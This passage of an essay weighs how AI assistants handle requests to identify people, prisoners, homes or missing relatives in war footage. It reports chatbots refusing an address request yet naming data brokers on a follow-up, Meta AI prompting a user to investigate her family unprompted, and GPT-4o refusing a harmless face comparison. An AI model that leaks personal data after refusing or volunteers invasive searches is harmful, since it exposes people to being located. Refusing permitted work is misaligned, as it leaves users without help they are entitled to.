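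Sherman then asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. When he asked where else he might find one, Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described types of sources, including data brokers, and named ten brokers when he asked for a list. He judged ChatGPT's answer slightly better because the user had to take another step, though that step was only a short follow-up question.

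He tested only one line of questioning, without naming a target, on models that their makers have since replaced. People have many innocent reasons to ask a general question about people-search sites, and a search engine would answer it too. Sherman puts the main blame on the brokers.

The same distinction applies to faces. If a student asks how face search works, the assistant should answer fully and name the tools. If a user has just uploaded a frame showing a prisoner and the assistant has refused to identify the person, it should not then say which site covers Russian social networks. The facts are the same, but in the second conversation they would help find a particular person. An assistant can tell this from the conversation, without guessing at the user's character.

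Assistants can also suggest searches that nobody requested. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that after a woman shared a video of herself and her daughter singing, Meta AI began prompting her to look into her family. A similar suggestion under a war video, such as "find out who this soldier is", would encourage people who had never thought of looking. Anthropic's constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted, and that is a good rule for suggestions like these.

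### Help that doesn't depend on recognising a face

An assistant can learn a name from a caption, a name tape or a news report without recognising anyone. OpenAI made a similar distinction for voices. According to a passage from its GPT-4o system card that ConductAtlas reproduces, the model should identify Abraham Lincoln from the words "four score and seven years ago", whoever reads them out, but should refuse to identify a celebrity from the voice alone.

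In war footage, the distinction between recognizing a face and relying on other evidence is useful but incomplete. An assistant can report that the BBC named a commander in a particular video, and the user can open the article and judge the evidence. But a name tape on a prisoner's uniform identifies him just as surely as his face does. The assistant should leave out the names of people in danger, whatever the source.

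Most fact-checks need other kinds of help:

- **Checking a caption.** The assistant can split the caption into claims about the place, date, people and event, and look for a source for each. Seven chatbots did badly when researchers asked them to trace news photographs, so the assistant should link to the page it relied on.
- **Comparing a speech with official channels.** It can look for the video on the leader's own accounts, search for a transcript and check what else the leader did that day.
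- **Tracing the earliest copy.** If it can't search by image, it can explain how to run a reverse image search and which frame to use.
- **Geolocating a public event.** It can suggest where a strike or a parade took place and list the buildings and roads that the user should compare with a satellite image.
- **Stating uncertainty.** It can separate what is visible from what it infers, and say what it searched and when.

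*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) describes a user who asked a model to identify a person in a photograph and provide personal information about them. The model refused and offered to discuss the costume and the scene. It then speculated about a fictional character and a themed event, with no way of knowing whether either guess was right. Guesses like these matter more in a war. If an assistant withholds a man's name but wrongly describes his jacket as a particular brigade's uniform, it has still linked him to that brigade.

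Assistants should also avoid judging a person's character or job from their appearance. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse questions such as "who is more dangerous?" when the picture offered no grounds for an answer. "Which of these men is the war criminal?" is the same kind of question. Poor picture quality can make even a plain description unreliable. Anthropic warns that Claude may invent details in images smaller than 200 pixels, and a face cropped from a drone video is often smaller than that.

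The assistant should also describe its refusal honestly. It should say "I don't name people from their faces" rather than "this man can't be identified", which may be false.

### Six requests

The table shows what each position would give an ordinary user, and in the last column what a vetted investigator would get.

| Request | Never name | Public figures only | Context and purpose | Vetted access |
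|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this Zelensky surrendering? | Checks the claim without judging the face | Says it looks like him and checks the claim | Says it looks like him and checks the claim | Nothing extra needed |
| The caption says this is General X; is it? | Checks the caption | Also compares the face, if he is a senior commander | Also compares the face, if the request seems harmless | A comparison score and its error rate |
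| Who is this soldier in an execution video? | No name | No name | Probably no name | Possible names, as leads |
| Who is this prisoner? | No name | No name, with rare exceptions | No name | Only for tracing bodies and prosecutors |
| Where is this private house? | The rule doesn't cover it | The rule doesn't cover it | No address | A location, if the house is evidence |
| Is this my missing brother? | No comparison | No comparison | Possibly a comparison | A comparison by a tracing service |

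The four positions differ less than the debate about them suggests. Under three of them, an assistant would normally not name the soldier or the prisoner, and under all four it can give the user asking about Zelensky what he needs. The positions differ mainly on lesser-known generals and missing relatives. Rules about faces don't cover the house.

**Is this Zelensky surrendering?** The user wants to know whether Ukraine's president has told his troops to give up. The assistant should look for the announcement on his official channels and in news reports from several countries, and mention the fake surrender video from March 2022 if the clip matches it. It should also say when it searched, because the search could miss an announcement made minutes earlier.

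An assistant that is allowed to recognise public figures can add that the man looks like Zelensky, but this tells the user almost nothing and may mislead one who takes the resemblance for confirmation. The public-figures rule therefore helps less here than its supporters claim. But a reply that stops at "I can't identify people in images" would fail the user.

**The caption says this is General X; is it?** Including a name in the question biases the assistant toward agreeing. When researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro who was in their obscured picture, it didn't suggest DiCaprio, but in the same experiments it could find reasons why he might be there. An assistant asked "is this General X?" may likewise list similarities it would never have noticed without the name.

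A false caption can also lead an assistant to reject a genuine picture. When Bao and colleagues captioned famous photographs with the wrong event, GPT-5.6 called 83.9 per cent of the genuine ones fake, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 80.6 per cent. With no caption, the figure was about 15 per cent for both. The mismatch apparently led the models to judge the picture fake rather than the caption wrong. An assistant should therefore report on the picture and the caption separately, since an authentic photograph can have a wrong caption.

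The best answer starts with the earliest copy of the photo or video and its original caption. If the man shown is said to be a senior commander who appears in public, the assistant can also reasonably compare his face with official portraits. If he turns out to be somebody else, the user needs to know only that the claim is false.

**Who is the soldier in this execution video?** The assistant should refuse to identify him. He may be the killer, a bystander or the victim, and the assistant may not be able to tell which. In the search described earlier, only about 4 per cent of the matches for an unknown soldier were right. Even if the name is correct, an ordinary user can do little with it except publish it.

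An assistant can help the user get the video to investigators. The user should keep an untouched copy, note when and where he found it, and submit it through the International Criminal Court's online portal or to a national war crimes unit. The assistant can also help work out where the video was filmed, which a prosecutor will need to know in any case.

If a court or a reliable newsroom has named someone in a wartime photo or video, the assistant can report the name, but it should give the source and date and repeat any hedge. In March 2023, an assistant that dropped the word "probably" from the Ukrainian army's first statement would have wrongly identified the murdered prisoner as Tymofii Shadura. The assistant could reasonably give vetted investigators lists of possible names, provided they treat the names as leads and a second person reviews them.

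**Who is this prisoner?** The law of war protects prisoners from public curiosity, and a prisoner can't freely agree to appear on camera. An ordinary user doesn't need his name to judge whether the video is genuine or old. The assistant can help with those questions and suggest blurring his face before sharing the clip. It should treat what he says with caution, because his captors may have told him what to say.

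The assistant should refer a user who thinks he recognises a relative in a video of a prisoner to the Red Cross. The Geneva Conventions require states to report the prisoners they hold, and the tracing agency of the International Committee of the Red Cross passes this information between the two sides. A user who believes the video shows a crime against the prisoner can also send it to prosecutors. In both cases the information reaches someone who can act on it, and the prisoner's name does not become public.

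**Where is this private house?** A rule that covers only faces would let an assistant answer this, but an address can be more dangerous than a name because it tells an attacker where to go. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4V could generally identify only the city where a picture was taken, so withholding names protected most people from being found. By 2026 Anthropic's best model placed almost a quarter of its test photographs within a kilometre of the correct location.

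The assistant should refuse to give the address or coordinates of an undamaged home, or to narrow down its location step by step. A user checking a caption rarely needs such detail. If a picture captioned as Kyiv shows a Turkish road sign, the answer "this appears to be in Turkey" is enough to refute the caption.

Requests to locate a bombed house are harder, since the location may be evidence of an unlawful attack. But publishing it could endanger survivors who may still live next door, and the angle of the shot may reveal who filmed the damage. If news reports already give the street, repeating it adds little risk. Otherwise the assistant can name the town or district and leave the exact point to investigators, who can give it to a court without publishing it.

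**Is this my missing brother?** Refusal is hardest to defend here because the user already has the name, supplies photographs of his brother and asks for a one-to-one comparison, which is much more reliable than a search. Assistants have refused such requests even in harmless settings. In tests for *MMPB* (2025), GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when researchers gave it a labelled photograph of a person and asked whether the same person appeared in another. When asked why, it cited safety rules on identity, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

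The assistant can't tell whether the man in the photographs is really the user's brother. He might be a deserter whom the user's unit is looking for. A husband could make the same request to find the wife who left him, calling her his sister. But the user learns little from a comparison about where the man is unless the video shows it, so the risk is lower than when an assistant names an unknown person.

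Error is the larger problem, because a false "yes" could make a family mourn a man who is alive or hope for one who is dead. The user may judge his brother's face better than an assistant can, although relatives make mistakes too, as Shadura's sister did.

An assistant can help the user examine the video himself. It can suggest checking every frame for features that don't depend on facial expression, such as a tattoo, a scar or the shape of an ear, and comparing the video's date and place with his brother's last message. It should warn him not to post his brother's full name under the clip, because captors and fraudsters read the comments.

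It should then refer him to his national Red Cross or Red Crescent society or to the ICRC, which accept tracing requests from relatives. He will need his brother's full name, date of birth, unit and last known location, and he should mention the video. Tracing can take months, and it may fail if the other side doesn't report whom it holds. But a tracing service can compare the brother's details with official lists and contact the family privately if it finds him. If companies give anyone wider access to face comparison, tracing services have one of the strongest claims to it, because they can check a possible match against other records before telling a family.
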